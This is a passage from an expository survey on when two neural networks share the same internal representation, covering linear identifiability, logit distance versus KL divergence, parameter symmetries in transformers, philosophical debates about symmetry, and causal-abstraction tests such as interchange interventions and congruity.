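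3. Choose M outputs that satisfy the diversity condition. Make their differences the columns of a matrix L for the first network and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.
4. Because the columns of L are independent, L has an inverse. So f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A also has an inverse, because the first network's vectors span all M dimensions, and without an inverse A would map the second network's vectors into fewer. The output differences are related by the inverse of Aᵀ, which keeps the scores the same.

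This result is called linear identifiability. A probe that multiplies f(x) by the weights w gives the same readings as a probe that multiplies f′(x) by the weights Aᵀw. So if a linear probe can read something from the last layer of one network, some linear probe can also read it from the last layer of the other. For the "bank" networks A and B, the matrix just exchanges the two numbers. In general it may also stretch some directions and shrink others, so the theorem does not guarantee that the distances or angles between inputs are the same in both networks. Lee and Kondor prove a similar result for equal scores, and show that a constant shift may also appear if the final step adds a constant to each score.

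The theorem places no requirements on the earlier layers, and the two networks may have different architectures. Their internals are related because the last step has the same form in both. This is analogous to Norton's argument, in which similar theoretical structure makes it possible to prove that two theories' predictions match. However, the theorem covers only the final representation, and researchers who look for beliefs often probe the middle of a network. A later layer can undo even a complicated rearrangement of a middle layer before the rearrangement affects the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe a comparable result for intermediate layers as an open problem.

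### Outputs that are close but not identical

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, this is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)) over all outputs y, where p and p′ are the two networks' probabilities. Researchers then average over inputs. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are equal, and training a network to predict data amounts to reducing a divergence of this kind.

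Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee that their final representations are nearly linear transformations of each other. For example, an image classifier might have one output vector per label, pointing in different directions around a clock face, with the representations of each label's pictures clustered around the matching direction. A second network puts the labels in a different order around the clock and moves each cluster along with its label. An invertible linear map of the plane can rotate, stretch or reflect the clock but cannot reorder the hours, so in general no such map connects the two networks. In both networks, though, each cluster is closest to its own label. If all the output vectors grow longer, both networks become almost certain of the same answers and the divergence approaches zero, while the clusters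 stay where they are.

In a simulation, the researchers increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. Their measure of linear similarity, the mean canonical correlation, never rose above 0.001. It is 1 if each set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other and close to 0 if they have no linear relation.

They found the same kind of reordering in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their linear similarity was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1 in each direction,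 so their behaviour was not close to identical. The final layer also had only two dimensions for ten labels, which leaves much less room than in a normal network. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations and closer output distributions, as judged by a measure other than KL divergence.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identify a measure of behaviour that does give a guarantee. Logits are the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The logit distance first shifts each network's scores for an input so that they average zero, then takes the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. (Over many inputs, it is the square root of the average squared distance.)

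KL divergence and logit distance can differ greatly for the same pair of networks. For example, suppose two networks classify a picture of a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and "chair" 0.0001, the second reverses these two values, and both give the rest to "cat". The KL divergence is about 0.002, because it weights each disagreement by the probability of the output. The logit distance is about 3.3, because it counts a tenfold disagreement equally however likely the output is. If the "dog" and "chair" probabilities were all a thousand times smaller, the divergence would fall to about 0.000002 but the logit distance would stay at about 3.3.

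The scores of unlikely outputs matter because they help determine where the picture's vector lies. A high score for "cat" places the vector near the cat direction, and the scores for "dog" and "chair" determine which side of that direction it is on. In the example, someone who saw only the networks' answers would need thousands of samples to notice the difference, or millions after the change, but someone who could read the scores would notice it immediately.

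The guarantee takes this form:

linear similarity ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

Here d is the logit distance, m is the number of dimensions in the final layer, and μ measures how much the scores vary along the least used of those dimensions. A small logit distance therefore ensures similar representations unless the network barely uses one of its dimensions. The same paper proves that if a linear probe can read a concept from one network, the error of the best linear probe on the other network has an upper bound proportional to d².

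KL divergence also gives a guarantee if no output's probability falls below some minimum τ. The value of d² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is more than 23 million. The divergence would have to be extremely small for the bound to rule anything out.

The researchers tested what this means for distillation. They trained some of the new networks (the students) to minimise the KL divergence from the original network (the teacher), and others to minimise the differences between their scores and the teacher's. They used five teachers for each dataset and five students per teacher. The datasets were an artificial one with 7 labels, CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and SUB, a set of synthetic pictures that each show a bird from one of 33 classes with one of 33 attributes, such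 as crest colour. The researchers had trained the SUB teachers so that a linear probe could read the attribute from the final layer. The table gives results for students that minimised absolute differences in scores, and squared differences gave similar results.

| Dataset | What the student matched | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
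| Artificial | Probabilities (KL) | 0.999 | – | 0.580 |
| Artificial | Scores | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 0.480 | – | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scores | 0.492 | – | 0.767 |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

On the bird pictures, the KL students named the class slightly better than their teachers, which scored 0.91. But a probe for the attribute scored 0.92 on the teachers and little better than chance (0.03) on the students. So students that were about equally good at the task differed greatly in whether they kept a concept that people can recognise.

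The comparison is imperfect because, on the artificial data and the bird pictures, the students that matched scores also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher. The other students were therefore further from the teacher by both measures and may simply have trained less well. Matching scores can also make a student copy noise in the teacher's scores for outputs that rarely occur. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models. The distilled language models whose probes for unsafe requests kept working do not necessarily contradict these results, because the probe came from the same network before distillation. The similarity could have come from that shared starting point rather than from the match in outputs.

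### Why the earlier layers can differ

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for them to describe every optimal solution exactly. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to give the output.

Many pairs of weight matrices have the same product and so compute the same function. For example, stretching the hidden activity in one direction and shrinking the second-layer weights along that direction by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. If the hidden layer has more units than the task needs, it can also contain activity that doesn't affect the output. The diversity condition rules out such activity, but a hidden layer need not satisfy it. Two networks can also have the same hidden activity but compute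 different functions if they differ only in W₂.

The researchers compare hidden layers by their similarity matrices, which list the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. In one task, the inputs are random codes for items in a family tree of categories, and the network has to output each item's place in the tree. All the solutions they examine reach the same minimal error, but in some of them the similarity matrix shows a clear pattern unrelated to the tree.

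This can make common ways of comparing networks misleading. For each of two different functions, the researchers took a random walk through the weight settings that leave the function unchanged. The similarity scores between the two walks drifted in and out of statistical significance, although neither function changed. Predicting one network's hidden activity from another's could also mislead. A hidden layer with a lot of extra activity was good at predicting a layer with little, but the reverse prediction failed, even when both networks computed the same function.

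The link between function and representation returns if one considers only the solutions with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has to multiply its input by 4. The two weights can be 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 100 and 0.04, and for an input of 1 the hidden activity is then 1, 4 or 100. The sum of squares is smallest, at 8, when both weights are 2 or both are −2. The hidden activity is then 2 or −2, and its product with itself is 4 either way. In larger networks, the same requirement removes hidden activity that does not affect the output, because producing it would add to the sum of squares. It also fixes the scale of each direction in the hidden space. Only rotations and reflections of that space remain, and they do not change dot products, so the function and the training inputs determine the similarity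 matrix.

Solutions that keep the hidden activity small, instead of the weights, also have a fixed similarity matrix, but it differs from the one for the smallest weights. In the family-tree task, the small-activity matrix showed the hierarchy clearly, while the small-weight matrix showed it only weakly because it also depended on the random input codes.

Braun and colleagues suggest that real networks and brains might nevertheless favour economical solutions because both kinds of economical solution withstand random disturbances to the weights better than the others do. Robustness to input noise does not favour them in this way, since some solutions with arbitrary hidden activity are as robust to that noise as any solution can be. A network can also perform well on new inputs without its representation reflecting the task.

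Real networks have non-linear steps. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of non-linear units in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They examine a broad class of weight changes that leave the function the network computes unchanged, and prove that each affects the hidden activity through some combination of adding, duplicating and rescaling units, and the reverses of these operations. For example, a unit with an output weight of zero does not affect the network's output but still contributes to the similarity matrix.

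One example uses XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting points gave six different networks with two hidden units each. These fell into two families that solved the task with different functions, and the similarity matrices of the two families were almost uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a unit whose output was not used, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. This left the network's function unchanged but moved its similarity matrix close to that of the other family. A researcher who relied on the matrix would have grouped the enlarged network with networks that compute a different function, and separated it from the original.

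Theiss and colleagues divide the similarity matrix into an essential part, from units that the function needs, and an auxiliary part. In the XOR example, the auxiliary part caused the misleading match. It resembles Norton's superfluous structure, and a warning like Bradley's applies because in some groups, the units cancel each other's effects on the output. The whole group is superfluous, but removing a single unit changes what the network does.

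Under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest norm again gives a unique similarity matrix, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the function. Many training methods penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this solution but does not guarantee that they reach it. Observing a network's outputs is not enough to determine whether it has come close enough, because that depends on its weights.

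## The view that representations are the same up to permitted changes of coordinates

Networks A and B in the "bank" example hold different numbers only because their two coordinates are swapped. It seems natural to say that both contain the same representation in different notation, much as 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. Under this view, the networks must have identical outputs, and their internal activity must also match after a permitted change of coordinates. It is hard to decide which changes to permit, because very few networks share a representation if only exchanges of coordinates count, and nearly all do if every reversible rearrangement counts.

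Yao and colleagues want researchers to make this decision explicit. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions or in similar linear ways. They argue that it is a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations are the same.

### The four parts of a claim

For Yao and colleagues, a claim about a representation is complete only if it names four things:

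- an equivalence group, which is the set of transformations that the researcher treats as mere changes of description
- the object that the claim is about, such as a direction or a subspace, and how each transformation changes it
- the procedure that extracts the object from the network's activity
- the property that the researcher asserts of the object

Suppose a researcher subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for geography and for chemistry, and reports that the two difference vectors are parallel. This result should hold in any permitted coordinates, so the procedure (subtracting averages) and the property (being parallel) must each meet a condition.

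The procedure F must be equivariant, meaning that changing the coordinates of the activity and then applying F gives the same object as applying F and then changing the coordinates of the result. The property P must be invariant, meaning that it holds of an object exactly when it holds of the transformed object. For a permitted transformation g, a representation φ and an object m, these conditions are F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

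Subtracting averages meets the first condition even if g stretches some directions more than others. With averages of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1). Stretching the second coordinate by 3 turns the averages into (1, 0) and (1, 3), and their difference is (0, 3), which is the old difference stretched the same way. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, does not meet the first condition. The vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) vary most along the first axis. After the same stretch they vary most along the second, even though the stretch does not move the first axis.

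Yao and colleagues concentrate on three groups, each of which contains the next. All consist of transformations of the form h′ = Ah + t, where h is an activity vector, A is a matrix and t is a constant shift. Their audit of common measurements finds the largest group under which each one stays the same. The table gives a selection. (Linear CKA, or centred kernel alignment, is a score that compares how two networks arrange the same inputs.)

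| Group | Permitted A | What the group preserves | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix | Straight lines, the dimension of subspaces and where they intersect | Rank, canonical correlation |
| Similarity | A rotation or reflection, with uniform scaling | Angles and ratios of distances as well | Cosine between two directions, nearest neighbours, linear CKA |
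| Isometry | A rotation or reflection | Lengths and distances as well | Norms, distances, the size of an intervention |

A claim that holds under a larger group of coordinate changes is stronger, because it depends less on how the representation was written down. But fewer properties stay the same under a larger group. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues that applies when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. Unless the activity vectors are linearly dependent, some invertible linear map then turns one network's vectors into the other's, whatever the two networks have learned. With 1,000 dimensions and 500 sentences, finding that two representations are the same up to a linear map therefore gives almost no information about whether the networks learned the same concept.

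The choice of group also helps reconcile results about networks with the same behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues compared final layers by canonical correlation, which ignores every affine change. Braun and colleagues compared hidden layers by dot products, which only rotations and reflections preserve in general. Two networks can therefore agree by the first measure and disagree by the second.

The group of permitted changes can also differ between steps of one analysis. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, ends with canonical correlation but first discards the directions in which the activity varies least. Stretching the space can change which directions those are, so the full method is not affine-invariant, even though its last step is. Yao and colleagues also discuss a study of how chatbots decline requests, which used one estimated vector for two purposes that require different notions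 of sameness. The combined conclusion was stronger than either use supported.

### The same outputs with different angles

A network's activity vectors and readout weights can change without affecting its outputs. For example, a small network might have two activity vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a readout of (2, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1 and adds the results. The outputs are 2 and 3. Multiplying the second coordinate of each vector by 3 and dividing the second readout weight by 3 leaves both outputs the same.

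| | Original coordinates | Stretched coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activity for the first input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activity for the second input | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Readout | (2, 1) | (2, 1/3) |
| Outputs | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Cosine between the two activity vectors | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Interpretability researchers often measure how similarly a network treats two inputs by the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent them. In this example, the cosine falls by more than half, but none of the network's outputs change. If the affine group is the right set of permitted coordinate changes, the cosine can't show that the network treats two inputs as similar.

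In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) did the same to trained networks. Cain multiplied the activity just before the final layer of an image classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the classifier's last weights to compensate. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour, although the network classified every image as before. A pure rotation left the cosines unchanged.

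The experiment inserts an extra matrix into the network. If a layer ends with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually no choice of the original weights would produce the stretched activity without it. So the experiment shows that cosines depend on coordinates, but not that training the same architecture could have produced those coordinates.

### Probes and displacements

The difference between the two activity vectors in the small network is a displacement, which gives the second vector when added to the first. Researchers call a displacement a steering vector when they add it to a network's activity to change its behavior. A probe for the second coordinate, by contrast, takes the dot product of the activity vector with (0, 1), which gives 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

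In the original coordinates, the displacement and the probe are both (0, 1). After the stretch, the displacement is (0, 3), and the probe must become (0, 1/3) to keep its outputs at 0 and 1. In general, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Stretching a coordinate makes displacements along it longer and the corresponding probe weights smaller.

This matters when someone uses a probe to steer, because adding the probe's weights to an activation can have different effects on two versions of the same network. In the original coordinates, adding the weights to (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and raises the output from 2 to 3. In the stretched coordinates, adding (0, 1/3) gives (1, 1/3) and raises the output only to about 2.11. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector also depends on the coordinates. Stretching reduces the cosine between the readout and the displacement from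 0.45 to 0.16, although their dot product, which is how much the displacement raises the output, is 1 in both cases.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that respects every invertible linear change of coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. To get a useful conversion, a researcher has to add structure, usually a standard of length and angle. The conversion then respects isometries, or similarities if only directions matter and not lengths.

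Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, derive the missing standard from how the network uses its vectors. Their method applies where an activity vector directly determines probabilities, as in the last layer of a language model. They average the network's output vectors, one for each possible next token, weighting each by the probability the network gives that token. They add the probe to this average and then find the activity vector that would produce the new average. The addition is valid because the output vectors must change in the same way as a probe to keep the scores the same when the activity changes coordinates, and so their average changes in that way too.

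Park and colleagues prove that if a vector brings the probe to a chosen reading while changing the output probabilities as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, their method reaches it. In one test, they steered Gemma 3 towards third-person verbs in a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and" run something. Adding the probe directly shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Their method moved probability from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". The proof assumes the researcher already has a good probe, and it does not cover middle layers, whose activity passes through further non-linear steps before it affects the probabilities.

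### What the architecture rules out

Yao and colleagues reject one possible way to avoid these difficulties, which is to count only rotations and reflections so that all lengths and angles are meaningful. They reject it because some networks permit other changes of coordinates too. If an architecture allows a change of coordinates that other weights can cancel exactly, a claim about the function the network computes must not depend on that change. The equivalence group must include every change the architecture allows at that point, and it may include others.

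The clearest case is attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head uses the residual stream to calculate a query and a key for every token, and scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give a score of 5. Doubling the second number in every query and halving it in every key gives (1, 4) and (3, 0.5), and the score is still 5. Scores also stay the same if every query is multiplied by any invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that for standard attention, under general conditions on the weights, the only changes that leave the function the same are these, similar ones elsewhere in each head, and reordering of the heads.

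These changes don't alter the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust angles there. But the angle between two keys can differ between networks that compute the same function. Many recent networks also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. This limits the permitted changes to separate rotations and scalings of pairs of coordinates, which can still change angles.

KeyDiff, a method for saving memory during long conversations, uses the cosines between keys to choose which ones to delete. It could therefore delete different tokens in two networks with identical outputs, which could then start to behave differently. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method performs well, but they question the use of cosines to explain why. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced another, a quantity that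 is always the same in equivalent networks. Methods that rank attention heads by their gradients (how strongly small weight changes would affect the training error) have a similar weakness, since *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling queries and keys can change the ranking.

The coordinate changes permitted at the residual stream depend on how the model normalizes vectors. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, builds on the fact that rotating a vector before the division has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. But a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay as separate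 weights and differ enough, the only rotations and reflections still permitted are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows reordering but no sign flips, except flipping every sign at once.

Sweeney tested whether the signs matter using an adapter, a small set of weight changes that improves a network at one task. He reordered the network's coordinates and flipped signs, then converted the adapter to match. Accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the change. When he converted the order but not the signs, accuracy fell to 0.523, about the same as with no adapter.

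Full rotations are again permitted if an engineer multiplies the gains into the next layer's weights, which leaves the network's outputs the same. None of these changes affects angles, so the architecture gives no reason to rule out comparing residual stream representations by cosine. Absolute lengths are a less reliable basis for comparison because RMSNorm divides by overall size, so doubling everything the network writes to the stream would barely change its outputs.

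### Two attitudes to symmetry in physics

Philosophers of physics disagree about what conclusions a symmetry justifies. Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, illustrates the dispute using Newton's absolute space, which defines the undetectable state of rest that Norton thinks superfluous. A body's absolute velocity is its velocity relative to that space. If every body in the universe moved 5 metres per second faster in the same direction for all time, their absolute velocities would be different, but nobody could detect the difference.

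Interpretationalists conclude at once that the original and the faster universe are one situation described twice. Motivationalists, including Møller-Nielsen, think the symmetry is only a reason to look for a clear account of what the two descriptions have in common. Until someone finds one, motivationalists take the descriptions to represent different situations. Galilean spacetime provides such an account for absolute velocity, because it distinguishes accelerated from unaccelerated motion without specifying which bodies are at rest.

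Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, recalls that Leibniz and others rejected absolute space early on and proposed a world of relative distances alone, but could not recover Newton's predictions from it. A workable replacement took centuries to find. Motivationalists take this as a warning. Newton's theory defines acceleration as a change in absolute velocity, so anyone who rejects absolute velocity without replacing it keeps the predictions but loses the explanation of them.

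Interpretationalists reply that a theory should not posit differences that nobody could detect. They can also point out that physicists have eventually found a suitable account for every well-understood theory with such a symmetry. In 2023 Luc described several intermediate positions. One is to treat the descriptions as equivalent from the start, keep looking for an account of what they share, and become less confident that they are equivalent if a long search fails. This seems more reasonable than either extreme because confidence then depends on the outcome of the search.

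Philosophers also disagree about what would count as an account. *Making Symmetry Explicit* (2026) separates reduction, which rewrites a theory using only quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged, from sophistication, which keeps the old variables but treats symmetry-related models as notational variants. Neil Dewar has proposed a version of sophistication in which one simply declares that the symmetry transformations preserve everything that matters. *Why gauge?* (2022) reports that critics call this sophistication "on the cheap".

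### Which attitude suits networks

Neither of these papers on symmetry discusses neural networks, but the same two attitudes are possible there. The dispute hardly matters for the exact symmetries of one architecture, because researchers can usually meet the motivationalist's demand by calculating from the weights what stays the same. In an attention head without position-dependent rotations, what stays the same is the product of the query and key matrices, W_QᵀW_K, which determines every attention score.

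François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose rewriting transformers in such terms, which is close to what philosophers mean by reduction. They borrow the idea from gauge theory in physics, though they do not claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the physicist's sense, and they leave experiments for later. They also propose replacing the tokens' activity vectors with a table of the dot products between them. The table stays the same when the vectors are rotated but not when they are stretched, so even this reformulation requires first choosing a group of permitted changes.

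Motivationalist caution makes more sense for two separately trained networks. If a linear map predicts one network's activity well from the other's, the two are similar in some respect, but the map does not show what they share or whether the rest of each network uses it in the same way.

In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) restored the internal representations of damaged copies of language models until they closely matched the originals, with a CKA score of about 0.99 at each layer, where 1 is a perfect match up to rotation, shift and uniform scaling. The copies still almost never chose the same next token as the original. When he trained them to match the original's outputs instead, they chose the same token 98% of the time, although their representations were no better aligned than before. A score of 0.99 leaves room for small differences that strongly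 affect later layers. Han's explanation is that later layers depend on the particular coordinates of a representation, so changing the coordinates is harmless only if those layers change as well.

Luc makes a similar point about physics when she restricts the debate to models of complete worlds. Moving everything in the universe three metres to the left may change nothing, but moving some particles three metres within a laboratory certainly does. Like those particles, a layer is part of a larger system, so two layers that match up to a rotation are the same representation only if whatever reads them has rotated too.

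### Discovered or chosen

Researchers can prove which changes of coordinates an architecture permits, so in this sense they discover part of the group of permitted changes. At the last layer of a language model, these changes are linear, and linear identifiability adds that, given enough diversity, such a change relates any two networks with the same form, width and outputs. Permitting changes beyond the architecture's own symmetries is an assumption, which Yao and colleagues regard as part of the hypothesis under test. They object to choosing a group merely because it makes a measurement behave well.

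Even the provable part depends on what counts as the same function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, considers networks that give identical outputs now but will later receive more training. The simplest example has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1. Suppose both networks are then trained to output zero. Adam, a common training method, reduces each weight by the same small amount on its first step, say 0.01. The networks are then no longer equivalent, because the first gives 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the second gives 9.99 × 0.09, or about 0.90.

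Kim proves that no standard training method avoids this if both networks learn at the same rate. In an experiment with a language model of 124 million weights, he rescaled pairs of matrices partway through training in a way that barely affected the model's performance at the time. By the end of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. So relative scale is just a detail of description if "function" means what a finished network outputs, but not if it includes how the network responds to further training. Similarly, absolute space was undetectable in Newton's theory but still played a role in it.

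One solution is to pick a standard set of coordinates. Kim rescales each pair of matrices until they are equally large. Two equivalent networks then train identically from that point, provided the training method's stored averages are changed to match. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales activity so that it varies equally in every direction. Such conventions make comparisons repeatable, but they can also create the pattern a researcher is looking for. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can make the directions for unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular, whether or not the network has learned to separate them.

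Training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in that network are facts about it, even if an equivalent network could have different angles. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but say that such facts concern those weights and the training that produced them. Generalising requires showing that the same geometry appears in other training runs.

How well a network's coordinates carry over to another network seems to depend on whether the two share an ancestor. Sweeney found that networks fine-tuned from a common original kept between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinates in place. Between networks from separate training runs, no overall matching of coordinates worked on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. An engineer who fits a monitor to one network and its close descendants may therefore be able to rely on that network's angles. Anyone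 who claims that two unrelated networks share a concept cannot rely on those angles, and needs to say in advance which differences between the networks would count against the claim.

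## The view that the same causal role in the same algorithm is required

A third view is that two representations are the same if they play the same causal role in the same algorithm. This criterion includes what the rest of the network does with a representation. A close match at one layer does not show this, as Han's repaired language models illustrate.

Applying this criterion requires a test of whether a network with millions of weights follows an algorithm with a few steps. The usual test is causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm and making the matching change inside the network always have matching effects.

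### Matched interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), works out whether the second pair matches (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

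A small network adapted from one of theirs solves the task by arithmetic. For the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, its first layer has four units:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂), q = max(0, x₂ − x₁), r = max(0, x₃ − x₄), s = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The units p and q are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. r and s do the same for the second pair. Later layers calculate a = p + q and b = r + s, and the output is max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

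In the proposed match, p and q together stand for B₁, with the value "same" when they are equal, and r and s stand for B₂. One can test this with an interchange intervention, which involves running the network on two inputs and copying p and q from one run into the other.

| Run | Input | p, q | r, s | Output | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | same, different | no |
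| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | different, same | no |
| First, with p and q from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | different, different | yes |

The network answers "no" to both original inputs but "yes" after the swap, just as the algorithm does when its B₁ changes to "different". In general, a causal abstraction needs a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every permitted intervention i, they must satisfy

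τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

This condition is stronger than correlation. Suppose the network had a fifth unit that also calculated p + q but had no connections to later layers. A probe could read B₁ from it perfectly, yet swapping its value would never change an answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that explaining a behaviour partly means saying what would happen if things were different, and a causal abstraction does this for each step of the algorithm. A causal abstraction also helps explain mistakes. If the first pair matches but someone sets p to 1, the network continues as if the pair didn't match, so it is natural to say that p and q now misrepresent the pair.

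In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely match separate groups of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but they did find suitable groups of coordinates after rotating the layer's activity. Their method, distributed alignment search, assigns a fixed number of coordinates to each step, then trains the rotation until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new inputs after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

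### Comparing algorithms that nobody has written down

Distributed alignment search needs a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. Sun and Toneva therefore look for a way to tell whether two networks follow the same algorithm without identifying it. They call an algorithm at a fixed level of detail an interpretation, and any network it describes an implementation of that interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Similarly, logicians count two theories that share a vocabulary as equivalent if exactly the same structures satisfy both.

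Since nobody can check every implementation, Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their measure, congruity, compares two networks, h₁ and h₂, in four steps:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task, so that the variant should still follow the original's algorithm.
2. Measure how far the representations of h₁ are from those of its own variant and from those of h₂. The distance is the error left by the best permitted linear map, in whichever direction the error is larger.
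3. Score one point if h₁ is at least as close to its own variant as to h₂. Then do the same for h₂ and its variant.
4. Repeat this for n rounds, add up the points to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both networks follow the same algorithm, h₂ is in effect another variant of h₁, so each network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. This gives an average of about one point per round and a congruity of about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, every round gives two points and congruity is 0. A total of 14 points from 10 rounds gives a congruity of 0.6.

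Sun and Toneva's first experiment used a task for which they knew the right answer. A network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms for this. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats, one of them by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checking for ties. They converted each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer in different sizes, all at least 96% accurate.

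Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected similarity between different algorithms for the same kind of task. Some of the similarity within each set of variants may exist because the researchers trained all of them to respond to interventions in the same way as one original transformer.

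The second experiment used language models and a task called indirect-object identification, in which a network given "When Ann and Tom reached the park, Ann handed the ball to" should continue with "Tom". Other groups had found that two sizes of GPT-2 solve it with the same circuit, meaning the part of a network that performs a task, and that the Pythia networks share a different circuit. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each network by replacing the activity of unimportant attention heads with activity from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

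This agrees with the earlier studies, except that Pythia-160M was unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. The researchers can only suggest that similar attention heads for copying names might be responsible. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower congruity between the families even if the algorithms were the same. A better test would compare two networks known to share an algorithm but drawn from different families.

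A third experiment compared how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts the next token. As the researchers expected, congruity was higher for tokens that depend mainly on grammar, such as full stops and closing brackets. But it was already 0.48 across all tokens, higher than the average among the sorting algorithms. A score therefore means little without a baseline from the same experiment. The language models are also old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023) and small (the largest network in the study has 2.8 billion weights).

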